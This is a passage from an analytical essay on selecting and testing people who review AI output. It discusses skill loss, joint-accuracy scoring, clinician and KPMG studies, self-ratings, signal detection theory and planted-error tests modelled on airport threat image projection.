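Lira also notes that readers can see what makes a letter good, such as short sentences and clear formatting, but can't see from the answer to a maths or programming problem how to reach it. The incentives also differed, because the letter writers knew that a paid test without AI was coming, while Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to finish the tasks as fast as possible. Most workplaces are probably more like the second situation.

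A reviewer who learns from good AI examples could become better at recognising good work, but might also pick up the system's mistakes. For example, someone who learned to write contracts from an AI system that always leaves out a certain clause may not notice when it is missing.

### Unaided skill and the ability to review

These experiments all measured how well people perform without AI, not how well they catch an AI system's errors. The last step of the argument, that losing knowledge makes people miss more errors, is therefore an inference.

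The inference is stronger in some cases than in others. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas without AI will probably also miss more of those that an AI system fails to mark. But the colonoscopy studies don't show whether the doctor would also become worse at dismissing false marks. Shen and Tamkin chose questions on debugging and reading code because programmers need those skills to supervise AI-written code, but participants didn't have to decide whether to accept such code. Rewriting a cover letter or adding fractions resembles reviewing even less.

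People who lose unaided skill might also lose less of their ability to review. Those who work with an AI system every day may learn how it fails while they forget some of their subject, and the two effects could partly cancel out. The link between subject knowledge and catching errors is also uncertain, since the correlation for Python proficiency was modest. To measure how AI use affects both unaided skill and reviewing, researchers could randomly assign people to work with or without AI for several months, then test their unaided skill and have them review outputs with planted errors.

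The research on AI is still young. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) looked specifically for evidence of harm and found 584 empirical papers. Only 21 were about recent AI tools, and most of those relied on people's own reports.

### Regular practice without the tool

The most common proposal for preventing skill loss is to have people work without AI from time to time. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend "AI-off practice", in which doctors do routine work or simulations with the system disabled, and they want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. The World Economic Forum article compares this to the requirement that pilots regularly fly without autopilot.

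None of these writers cites a trial of the remedy in people who work with AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite evidence that heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual flying skills, but this supports the claim that reliance weakens skill more than the claim that the remedy works.

The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that regular work without AI protects a reviewer's skill. After the AI system arrived, the researchers counted 648 examinations without AI and 734 with it. The doctors were therefore working without AI almost half the time, far more than anyone is likely to require of a reviewer, and the drop in detection appeared in those examinations. If AI caused the drop, working without it that often was not enough to prevent it.

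Practice without AI may work better if people also find out how they did. A doctor who misses an adenoma in an ordinary examination usually doesn't learn of it, but a simulator can show them what they missed. Simulation also lets doctors practice without giving patients a worse examination. This is a real concern with inexperienced doctors, since those in Norway found more polyps with AI.

The case for practice without AI seems strongest for beginners. The programmers who learned Trio without an assistant had to work through their own errors, and they did better on a later quiz. An employer could have new staff do their first tasks in an unfamiliar area without AI, or with AI only for explanations. New staff could start reviewing AI output once they can do some of the work themselves.

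## Judging reviewers by the results they get with a tool

Years of AI use and self-ratings are poor guides to who will be a good reviewer, and a qualification in the subject is only a partial one. An employer could also give candidates a realistic task and an AI system, then grade what they hand in. The grade measures their tool performance, meaning the quality of the work a person produces with an AI system. Only people who consistently get good results would qualify as reviewers.

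### The case for grading finished work

A graded task shows what people do, rather than what they think they can do, which is all a questionnaire records. In the studies by Das and colleagues and by Clerc and colleagues, students' answers about their own AI abilities or knowledge barely correlated with their results.

Tool performance also seems to measure something that other tests miss. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann had 667 people solve reasoning tasks with and without AI. They found that solving problems alone and solving them with AI are distinct enough abilities to measure separately. People who were better at inferring what others know and think did better with AI, but no better alone. An employer who tested candidates only without AI would miss this difference. However, the study's large gains (29 percentage points with GPT-4o) come from comparing people who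 had AI with people who didn't, so they partly reflect what GPT-4o can do by itself.

A realistic task also resembles the job more closely than a quiz does. Answering a multiple-choice question about invented quotations is easier than noticing one in a polished draft an hour before a deadline. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) argues that tests of AI literacy should measure how people use AI at work, including how they critically assess its output, rather than their grasp of abstract concepts. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) similarly argues that tests of AI systems need trials with real participants to be fully valid, even though such trials are slow and expensive.

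Grading the finished work also tests whether reviewers can fix errors. Some participants in the Dissanayake study recognised an error but failed to fix it, which a test of spotting mistakes alone would not have revealed.

Finally, a practical task excludes people who can't operate the system they are supposed to oversee. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* cites the view that an effective overseer needs causal power, which includes the ability to intervene, and epistemic access, or the means to know what is going on. Someone who can't stop an agent or find its log lacks some of both, however well they know the subject.

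### How the model's accuracy affects the score

The main objection is that the grade depends on the model as well as the person. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters.

Let *a* be the share of outputs that the model gets right, *h* the reviewer's catch rate, *r* the share of caught errors that the reviewer repairs, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. If each output is simply right or wrong, the share that is right after the review, called the joint accuracy, is:

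*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*hr*

Here *a*(1 − *f*) is the share of outputs that were right and stayed right, and (1 − *a*)*hr* is the share that were wrong until the reviewer fixed them. The value of *f* can be lower than the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer may flag a correct output, then look again and leave it alone.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 items right. Anna accepts everything and scores 90. Ben fixes 5 of the 10 errors but spoils 4 of the 90 correct items, so he scores 86 + 5 = 91. Only Ben is reviewing anything, but a grader who saw just the scores would think they were about equally good reviewers.

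Now suppose they both get a model that is right on 99 items. If Ben still repairs half the errors and spoils the same share of correct items, he gains half an item on average and loses about 4.4, so he scores about 95 while Anna scores 99.

| Items the model gets right | Anna, who accepts everything | Ben, who repairs half of the errors and spoils 4.4% of the correct items |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 60 | 77 |
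| 90 of 100 | 90 | 91 |
| 99 of 100 | 99 | 95 |

Ben beats Anna only while he repairs more items than he spoils. At his current rates, he stops beating her once the model is right about 92% of the time. To break even with the 99% model, he could spoil no more than about one correct item in 200.

Ben's score of 95 fairly measures how his reviews affect the final work. With the 99% model, they make it worse unless leaving an error in place does about nine times as much harm as spoiling a correct item. But the score is a bad measure of his ability to judge output, which is the same in every row of the table. Anna's 99 comes entirely from the model. She would catch no errors with any model, so an employer who was happy with her results could get the same results without paying her.

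The calculation assumes that Ben's rates stay the same. But a better model's remaining errors might be harder to spot, or he might trust the model more and change less of its output.

People can also raise their scores without getting better at telling right from wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues, in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, show that if people can't tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, "blindly" following more of them increases their expected accuracy. (This makes sense if the recommendations are usually right.)

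In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's two best candidate answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions that the model got right. On questions that it got wrong, their accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could be due to chance (p = .213), and they still adopted its wrong suggestion 61% of the time. An employer who saw only their overall scores might think their judgment had improved.

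### Clinicians who corrected an AI system

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw a real or simulated AI system's answer, and then made a final decision. The published counts are detailed enough to calculate the quantities in the formula, which the table gives for four of the studies. A repaired error is a case where the AI was wrong and the clinician's final decision was right. A spoiled answer is a case where the AI was right and the clinician's final decision was wrong.

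| What clinicians examined | AI errors repaired | Correct AI answers spoiled | AI alone | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 66.3% | 20.0% | 80.2% | 77.3% |
| Small bowel, for inflammation | 39.4% | 9.9% | 80.8% | 80.3% |
| Bowel, for active ulcerative colitis | 62.8% | 10.4% | 80.0% | 84.2% |
| Bowel, for colorectal lesions | 41.8% | 5.5% | 72.9% | 80.2% |

The radiologists who read knee scans corrected a larger share of the AI's errors than any other group in the table, but they scored lower than the AI. They corrected 203 of its 306 errors and changed 249 of its 1,242 correct answers to wrong ones. The doctors who looked for colorectal lesions corrected a much smaller share of errors but scored about 7 points higher than their AI system.

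The colorectal doctors changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones, but their system was also less accurate, which left them more room to improve on it. If the knee system had been right only 73% of the time, the radiologists' rates would have given a joint accuracy of about 76%, and they would have appeared to improve on the AI.

Clinicians using the AI failed to beat it in four of the seven studies, and in all four the AI had been more accurate than the clinicians were on their own. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI system can discourage people from correcting it. The formula gives a simpler explanation, since a stronger system leaves clinicians fewer errors to correct and more right answers that they might change to wrong ones. The knee radiologists were not reluctant to disagree with the AI, as they changed their minds in only 46 of the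 284 cases where they were wrong at first and the AI was right.

Research in other fields has produced similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a study of lie detection, participants who received predictions from a model that was right 90% of the time were themselves right 76% of the time.

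### Comparing people with the AI alone

An obvious remedy is to have the AI system do the task alone, then score people by how far they beat or fall short of that baseline. Anna would score zero with every model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who rely on all of an accurate system's decisions can perform well although they are "merely complying" with it. Scoring against a baseline at least stops such people from looking like good reviewers.

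Ben still gets a different score with each model (+17, +1 or −4). With the 99% model, even a perfect reviewer could gain only 1 point, while a careless one could lose far more. If employers used this score to rank candidates who all worked with the 99% model, Anna would still finish ahead of Ben.

A score of zero is also ambiguous. A reviewer who corrects four errors and introduces errors into four correct items gets the same zero as Anna, but needs very different advice. Counting how often people overrule the AI wouldn't show whether they were right to do so. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They can get every answer right if they overrule it only when it is wrong, but they get just a third right if they overrule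 it only when it is right.

The choice of test items also affects how useful reviewers appear. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time and an AI rater 87.7%. On the items where the AI was least confident, the humans were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. A test made of typical items would suggest that these raters added nothing, but the researchers got the best results by giving them the low-confidence items and leaving the rest to the AI.

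Scores can also depend on whether other people can see how someone uses the tool. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers could use recommendations from an AI that was right 85% of the time. When others could see how much the workers relied on the AI, one in four of those who would otherwise have been more than 85% accurate fell to 85% or below. Candidates in a hiring test also know that someone is watching how they use AI, so they may reject good advice to look independent.

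*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of earlier experiments, found tentative evidence that people and AI perform better together when the people find out whether their decisions were right. A single test without feedback could therefore underrate a reviewer who would soon learn when to trust the tool.

### The KPMG and University of Texas study

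In July 2026, the audit, tax and advisory firm KPMG and the University of Texas at Austin announced a study of KPMG's early-career staff. According to KPMG's *Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI* (2026), the researchers first ran an AI agent on a set of tasks by itself as a baseline, then had 523 staff in the United States work on the tasks with the agent. The methodology note in KPMG's *AI is redefining career success. Empower your talent to thrive* adds that participants had been at the firm for less than 18 months. Experienced managers designed the tasks, which included analysing financial information, identifying risks and developing recommendations.

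| Name of the group | Share of participants | Compared with the AI alone | How they typically worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifiers | 50.1% | Better | Framed the problem for the AI, applied knowledge of their field and refined the results over several rounds |
| Delegators | 25.8% | About the same | Accepted the output with little scrutiny |
| Apprentices | 24.1% | Worse | Criticised the output, but rarely improved it |

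The researchers also measured critical thinking, domain knowledge and AI literacy. Apprentices scored about as high as Amplifiers and higher than Delegators on all three, but produced the weakest work.

The formula helps explain how people who accepted almost everything could outscore people who criticised it. Delegators repaired few errors and spoiled little, so their results stayed close to the agent's, and the agent's work was competent. Apprentices took the risk of changing it. Suppose an agent correctly blames a fall in profits on freight costs, and an employee insists that it concentrate on marketing. The revised report is worse than the draft, and an employee who never read the draft would have done better. (Reports are rarely just right or wrong, so the formula fits them only loosely.)

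Delegators did well because the agent did well, so their results don't show that they are better reviewers. On a task like the Boston Consulting Group business case, where GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion, they would have failed if they had accepted the output.

Apprentices may also have differed from one another in their weaknesses. McCombs School of Business' *Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI*, the university's announcement, describes them as "often chasing irrelevant issues or steering the AI the wrong way". Chasing irrelevant issues leads to false alarms, which are a problem in any reviewing job. A reviewer who notices a real fault but steers the agent badly has trouble with repairs, and might still do well in a job that only involves approving or rejecting work. The announcement doesn't report how common each weakness was.

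Apprentices knew as much about their field as Amplifiers, but this is only weak evidence that subject knowledge doesn't matter. All of the participants were at the start of their careers, so differences in their knowledge were probably small compared with those between a beginner and a veteran. The researchers also compared the quality of reports rather than the number of errors people caught.

KPMG's involvement is a reason to be careful with the results. The firm ran the study jointly with the university, the participants were its own employees, and one of the researchers leads KPMG Studio. KPMG already uses the findings in client work and its own training, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that people can learn to add value to AI.

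The methodology note also omits how the researchers graded the reports, how close a result had to be to count as "comparable", and which model the agent used. The margin matters because the quality of an agent's reports varies between runs, so an employee who accepted everything could land above or below the baseline by luck. Luck alone probably doesn't explain the results, since about twice as many people beat the baseline as fell below it, but it could if the agent's solo reports happened to be unusually poor.

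The researchers don't recommend judging employees by finished work alone. HR Dive quotes their advice to "grade the process, not the deliverable", and they want employees to record why they accepted, changed or rejected the AI's output. These records would identify people who accept everything without thinking, but not necessarily good reviewers. The Apprentices would have had plenty of criticisms to write down, and someone would still have to know whether those criticisms were right.

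### Tool skill as an entry condition

A compromise is to require every reviewer to show basic skill with the tool and to test separately how well they detect errors. Candidates would get no extra credit for producing an excellent report with the tool. This would exclude people who can't intervene when they need to, without treating the model's accuracy as the reviewer's own.

Which skills count as basic should depend on the job. Someone who supervises a coding agent may need to open its log, rerun a test, undo a change or stop the agent. Gaube and colleagues likewise expect overseers to know which interventions are available and what they are likely to do. Someone who only approves colleagues' pull requests may need none of this. An employer that required them to get good code out of an agent first would turn away good programmers who have never used one. Opening a log is also much easier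 to learn than Python, so teaching a good candidate would often make more sense than rejecting them.

The entry test should be pass or fail. If an employer added together reviewers' tool-performance and error-detection scores, excellent prompting could make up for missing many errors. The employer also can't assume that better prompting leads to better checking. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, consultants who received an overview of prompting were, if anything, less likely to get the business case right.

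Two papers give good support for measuring error detection in two parts. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three studies and concludes that researchers should examine people's responses to correct and incorrect AI output separately. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) separately measures how well people stick to a right answer when the AI is wrong and how well they give up a wrong answer when the AI is right.

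In the knee study, when the AI disagreed with the radiologists, they kept 202 of their 223 right answers (91%) but gave up only 46 of their 284 wrong ones (16%). Their joint accuracy of 77% doesn't show either rate. With both rates, a hospital could see that these radiologists were already good at resisting bad advice but needed to get much better at recognising good advice.

These two measures require people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Many reviewers never do this, because their work starts with a finished draft. For them, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate are more practical.

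A separate test of error detection is only possible if somebody knows which outputs are wrong, and candidates who expect to find mistakes may check more carefully than they would at work. None of these studies tested the compromise by choosing reviewers this way and then counting the errors they caught.

An employer could keep much of the realism by having candidates do ordinary work with an AI system while assessors record how many errors the candidates catch, how many of those they repair and how many correct outputs they spoil. With a good model, ordinary work may contain too few errors to measure a catch rate, so the assessors would probably have to plant some. The separate figures would also help the employer assign people to jobs. Someone who catches most errors but struggles to repair them could decide what to reject and leave the repairs to a colleague who is better at using the system.

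## Measuring error detection with planted errors and tests

Planting errors takes a lot of work because somebody has to write believable mistakes, confirm that the other outputs are right and keep the answers secret. An employer might prefer to ask reviewers how good they are, test what they know about AI, or look at records of how they check. These methods take less work, but none of them directly shows whether a reviewer catches errors.

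### Self-ratings

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people judge their own work with AI. In the first experiment, 246 people in the United States worked on 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. They had to ask ChatGPT for help at least once on each problem, and afterwards they estimated how many they had got right. In the second experiment, almost half of the 452 participants worked without AI, and the researchers promised everyone extra money for an accurate estimate.

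| Group | Estimated correct answers out of 20 | Actual correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first experiment | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT, second experiment | 17.1 | 13.3 |
| No AI, second experiment | 13.6 | 9.7 |

People who used ChatGPT thought they had got about 17 answers right when they had got about 13. But people without AI overestimated their scores by just as much, so the second experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse at judging their own performance.

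ChatGPT averaged 13.65 correct answers by itself, slightly more than the people who used it. Participants in the first experiment thought it would get about 18. They may have based their estimates of their own scores largely on their opinion of ChatGPT. If so, a model that got 17 right would have made their estimates accurate without making them any better at spotting its mistakes.

In both experiments, ChatGPT users who gave higher estimates tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.34. Their confidence in individual answers was less informative, averaging 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones in the first experiment. Programmers who missed errors in AI-written code were also highly confident.

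Fernandes and colleagues also found that people with higher AI literacy assessed themselves less accurately. They measured AI literacy with SNAIL, the "Scale for the assessment of non-experts' AI literacy", in which people rate themselves on 31 items grouped into three subscales.

| SNAIL subscale | Correlation with overestimation, first experiment | Correlation with overestimation, second experiment |
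|---|---|---|
| Technical Understanding | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Critical Appraisal | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Practical Application | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Technical Understanding was the only subscale with a statistically significant correlation in both experiments. Critical Appraisal had one only in the second, and Practical Application, which is closest to tool skill, had none in either. A correlation of 0.2 is small and accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", which is a stronger claim than the results justify. SNAIL is itself a self-rating, so people who generally think highly of themselves would both get a high literacy score and overestimate their results.

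None of the SNAIL subscales had a detectable correlation with the number of problems people got right, which matters more for choosing reviewers. Hiring the people with the highest SNAIL scores would have brought no detectable improvement on this task.

People can also underestimate themselves. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, 704 adults who practised fractions predicted their scores on a six-question test they would take without AI. In every group, the average score was between half a question and one question higher than predicted. An employer therefore can't correct self-ratings by subtracting a fixed amount.

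*How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared self-ratings with test scores more directly, in a survey of 288 current and future teachers in Taiwan. The teachers rated their own ability to understand, use and evaluate AI and to handle its ethical problems, then answered multiple-choice questions on the same areas. The correlations between ratings and test scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Teachers' ratings of how well they evaluate AI correlated at only 0.10 with their scores for evaluating what AI can do.

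Unreliable scores partly explain why these correlations are weak, but correcting for them would raise the highest correlation only to about 0.3.

Zhang and colleagues used a statistical method to sort the teachers into groups with similar patterns of self-ratings and test scores. One group of 43 rated themselves highly but did relatively badly on the test, while another group of 59 gave themselves low ratings but scored near the average. A school that selected AI reviewers by self-rating would favour the first group over the second. When the researchers separately analysed the 186 teachers who had previously learned about AI literacy, they found 75 with slightly above-average self-ratings and average or lower scores. They didn't find this pattern among the other 102, but this doesn't prove that courses make people overconfident.

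### Knowledge tests

A knowledge test at least has right answers. In one question, Zhang and colleagues asked teachers to choose the classroom task that best suits a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. The right answer was brainstorming character designs for a video game.

There is some evidence that such tests predict what people can do with AI. In *GLAT*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) developed a 20-question multiple-choice test about generative AI and had 83 university students do learning tasks with a chatbot. Test scores predicted how well students did on the tasks better than the students' ratings of their own proficiency with ChatGPT did.

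A short test can be more useful than asking people to rate their own skill, but Jin and colleagues measured tool performance, not the ability to catch errors. They also warn that in this kind of study, a lack of subject knowledge can look like a lack of AI literacy.

A general AI test doesn't measure knowledge of the subject being reviewed. A teacher who knows what the temperature setting does in an AI model could still miss a wrong date in a history worksheet. These tests can also be too easy for the people an employer most wants to compare. Nineteen teachers in the Taiwanese study scored too high for the questions to measure how much they knew.

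An employer could still use a knowledge test to find gaps in what a candidate knows about how AI tools fail. If a candidate doesn't know that a coding agent can work without a record of earlier requests, the employer can discover this with less effort by asking a question than by planting an error. The questions would have to be about the system the candidate will review, and someone would have to update them when that system changes.

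### Records of how people check

Records of people's work show whether they check at all. Aalto University reports that most ChatGPT users in the experiments rarely wrote more than one prompt per question. In the first experiment, people sent 11,944 prompts for 4,920 attempts at a problem, about 2.4 per attempt, so a minority must have written many more.

After Fernandes and colleagues removed the prompts that mostly copied the problem, 3,074 remained. Some were checks, such as questions about a particular answer option or about how confident ChatGPT was, and others were greetings. A manager who counted prompts to measure checking would count the greetings too.

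*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, proposes several better indicators. One compares how often a reviewer overrules the AI system with how often the system is wrong. If the system makes mistakes and the reviewer never overrules it, the reviewer isn't really reviewing. Another compares the time a reviewer takes with the time available, which can show when nobody could do the job properly. Ghanem presents no data on how well these indicators work.

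They should be good at identifying people who accept everything, like Anna in the earlier example, but much worse at identifying good reviewers. Nearly all the reviews in the Dissanayake study went beyond the required check, but reviewers still missed most of the silent errors.

### What the experts in EduPanel noticed

Researchers can plant errors and then compare what a reviewer flagged with what was wrong. The *EduPanel* study reports enough detail to show the strengths and weaknesses of this method.

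Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, rated 12 teaching videos on physics, biology, maths and computer science. They scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's score and reasoning for each quality, rated how far they agreed with it, and could change their own score. The researchers told them that the AI could be wrong, but not that some of its scores were deliberately false. Each false score differed from the AI's original by at least two points.

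The experts caught 44% of the errors overall, including 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. They caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

The experts rarely changed their own scores, revising 21% of them where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. The researchers conclude that experts often recognised bad output without acting on it.

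Leaving a score alone could be the right response, though. Suppose an expert gave a video 2 for pacing and then saw a false AI score of 5. An expert who disagreed with the AI would keep the 2, but so would one who ignored it, so the researchers couldn't tell from the final scores who had noticed the error. They could tell only because they had also asked the experts to rate how much they agreed with the AI. A test of reviewers similarly needs a way to record that a reviewer flagged an error, even if they then leave the work unchanged.

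### Separating ability from caution

A catch rate of 44% might mean that the experts couldn't see most of the errors, or that they flagged a score only when they were fairly sure. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these explanations.

The theory assumes that every output gives a reviewer an impression of how wrong it is. Wrong outputs seem worse on average, but some correct outputs look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer flags every output that seems worse than a certain threshold. In the standard version of the model, the impressions from correct outputs and from wrong outputs each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, which is called the equal-variance assumption.

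The calculation uses a function called *z*, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations above or below the mean. For a share *p*, *z*(*p*) is the value with that share of a standard normal distribution below it. Half of the distribution is below its mean of 0, so *z*(0.5) is 0. *z*(0.10) is −1.28, and *z*(0.44) is −0.15.

The experts flagged 10% of correct scores, so their threshold was 1.28 standard deviations above the average correct score on the scale of how wrong things looked. They flagged 44% of planted errors, so the same threshold was 0.15 standard deviations above the average planted error. The two averages were therefore 1.28 − 0.15 = 1.13 standard deviations apart. This distance is called sensitivity, or *d*′. If *h* is the catch rate and *f* is now the false-alarm rate, the formula is:

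*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

A reviewer who can't tell right from wrong has a *d*′ of 0, however many outputs they flag. The position of the threshold has its own formula:

*c* = −½[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]

A threshold of 0 is halfway between the two averages. A positive value means the reviewer needs stronger evidence before flagging something, and a negative value means they flag things more readily. The experts' threshold was about 0.72.

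| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Threshold (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in EduPanel | 44% | 10% | 1.13 | 0.72 |
| Clara, an invented reviewer | 70% | 27% | 1.14 | 0.04 |
| Programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment | 49% | 26% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Clara's sensitivity, or ability to tell correct output from incorrect output, is almost exactly the same as the experts', but she catches more errors because she flags more output of both kinds. An employer who looked only at catch rates would think she was far better than the experts. The programmers' sensitivity was only about half the experts'.

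The best threshold depends on the job. If 20 of 100 outputs are wrong, the experts would catch about 9 errors and wrongly flag 8 correct outputs, while Clara would catch 14 and wrongly flag about 22. Clara's approach makes sense if a missed error could kill a patient and a false alarm wastes five minutes, but less sense if every flag delays a shipment by a week. An employer can ask a reviewer to be more or less cautious, but low sensitivity is harder to fix, because the reviewer has to learn to see a difference they currently miss.

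Measured sensitivity also depends heavily on which response counts as a flag. If the EduPanel researchers had counted a changed score, the rates of 21% and 17% would have given a sensitivity of only 0.15, and the same people would have appeared almost unable to recognise the errors.

The equal-variance assumption may be wrong. If some mistakes are obvious and others very hard to notice, the impressions from wrong outputs will probably vary more than those from correct ones. Two reviewers with the same ability but different thresholds could then get different values of *d*′. Ratings help because researchers can calculate results for several thresholds instead of one.

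The EduPanel researchers did this and got an area under the curve of 0.77, which is the probability that a randomly chosen planted error gets a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct score, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. Under the equal-variance model, a sensitivity of 1.13 predicts about 0.79, so the two measures agree fairly well. Both measures combine all 12 experts' ratings, so individual experts may have been much better or worse.

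### How many planted errors are enough

If a reviewer catches 7 of 10 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 40% to 89%. If they catch 70 of 100, it runs from about 60% to 78%. An employer who planted only 10 errors could hardly distinguish a poor reviewer from an excellent one.

Suppose a test contains 10 planted errors and a reviewer must catch at least 7 to pass. A reviewer who catches half of all errors on average would pass 17% of the time, and one who catches 80% would fail 12% of the time. With 100 errors and a pass mark of 70, each of these mistakes would happen less than 1% of the time.

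Sensitivity is even less certain, because it also depends on the false-alarm rate. If Clara took a test with 10 planted errors and 30 correct outputs, the interval for her *d*′ of 1.14 would run from about 0.2 to 2.1. With 100 errors and 300 correct outputs, it would run from about 0.8 to 1.4. (If a reviewer catches every error, the formula can't give a finite answer at all unless the researcher adjusts the counts, and the adjustment makes a big difference in a short test.)

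Employers may also want to know which kinds of error a reviewer misses. Ghanem recommends reporting results separately for each kind, because a reviewer could be good at finding mistakes in how a program uses memory but bad at finding mistakes in who it gives access to. This is sensible, but if 100 errors are split evenly among five kinds, the employer has only 20 of each and can be much less certain how well the reviewer finds any one kind.

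### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

A precise catch rate isn't much use if the planted errors are unlike those the reviewer will meet at work. The EduPanel researchers altered 34 of the AI's scores but discarded 8 of them, either because the experts didn't clearly agree on the right score or because spotting the error took knowledge that the video didn't provide. This made the test fairer, but it also removed errors that only a subject expert could find. If an employer builds a test this way, subject knowledge will seem less important than it is.

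A whole group of reviewers can miss an error that takes subject knowledge to detect. One of the biology videos placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, a kind of cell division, although cells copy their DNA before division begins. The AI system detected the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they didn't know enough to judge it.

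Test writers can make the same mistakes as reviewers. If they think a faulty output is correct, they will count a false alarm against a candidate who flags the fault. In the EduPanel study, a single researcher decided the right scores after considering the experts' ratings, their discussion and the AI's comments. The sensitivity results still held when the researchers used the experts' average scores instead, but the average would also have been wrong about the DNA. For a high-stakes test, several subject experts should check the supposedly correct outputs without seeing the AI's comments on them.

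The study can't show whether experts catch the AI's own mistakes as often as planted ones. Only 6 of the 86 unaltered scores were more than one point off, and the researchers left those 6 out of the comparison.

Ghanem proposes that an organisation divide the share of the AI's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors that they miss. If a reviewer misses 60% of the AI's errors and 30% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2. Ghanem treats a ratio above 1 as a sign that the reviewer and the AI tend to fail on the same things, which could happen if the reviewer reads the AI's answer before forming an opinion.

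But planted errors might just be easier to see. Unless the two sets of errors are equally hard to spot, a ratio of 2 could result from either this or a shared blind spot. Either way, the employer would know that a result based on planted errors is too optimistic.

Employers can make tests more realistic by collecting mistakes that the AI system has made and putting them into new work. A hospital could use errors that doctors found once a patient's condition became clear. But the collection will contain only mistakes that somebody noticed, so the hardest ones to detect will be missing.

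### Rare errors and airport screening

Errors are much more common in most tests than in ordinary work. About a quarter of the EduPanel scores used to calculate the catch and false-alarm rates were planted errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research showing that people check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of those errors.

Signal detection theory explains part of this. Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity of 1.13 and wants to be right as often as possible. If half of the outputs are wrong, their best threshold is 0, and they will catch about 71% of the errors. If only one output in ten is wrong, most outputs that look slightly suspicious are correct, so the best threshold rises to 1.94. The reviewer will catch only about 8% of the errors, even though their ability to tell right from wrong is the same.

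This is an extreme case, because reviewers aren't usually rewarded only for how often they are right. If missing an error were nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold in the second case would go back to 0. But reviewers would have to know this and adjust their threshold. When errors are rare, reviewers may also pay less attention, which would lower their sensitivity as well as raise their threshold.

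A test with a realistic error rate takes a long time. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a test with 100 errors needs 2,000 outputs. At six minutes each, that is 200 hours of reviewing.

Airport security has a similar problem, since real bombs are too rare to show which officers would miss one. For decades, airports have used threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag during an ordinary shift. An officer who thinks there is a threat presses a button. A message then says whether the threat was a projected image, and the system records hits and misses.

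Planting errors in normal work spreads the test over months. If a company planted one error in every 50 AI outputs and a reviewer checked 40 outputs a day, the company would have results for 100 planted errors after 125 working days, or about six months. The reviewer would still see more errors than usual, but far fewer than in most experiments. Airport officers also know that a projected threat could appear at any time. This may make them more alert, but the effect lasts for the whole job, so the results still describe how they normally work.

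The method doesn't transfer perfectly to AI output. A projected bomb exists only on the screen, but a planted error in a contract could reach a client if the reviewer misses it, so the company would need a system that restores the correct text before anyone uses the contract. Pictures of bombs are also easier to reuse than planted errors, because a bomb is a threat in any bag, while whether a sentence in a contract is wrong depends on the rest of the contract. Officers can learn to recognise pictures that appear repeatedly, and reviewers could likewise learn to recognise errors that a company plants repeatedly. Ghanem recommends keeping test material secret and replacing it regularly.

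False alarms are harder to measure in both jobs. When an officer flags a bag without a projected threat, someone has to search it to find out whether the officer was wrong. Likewise, someone who knows the subject has to check any AI output that a reviewer flags if it has no planted error.

### When the AI system changes

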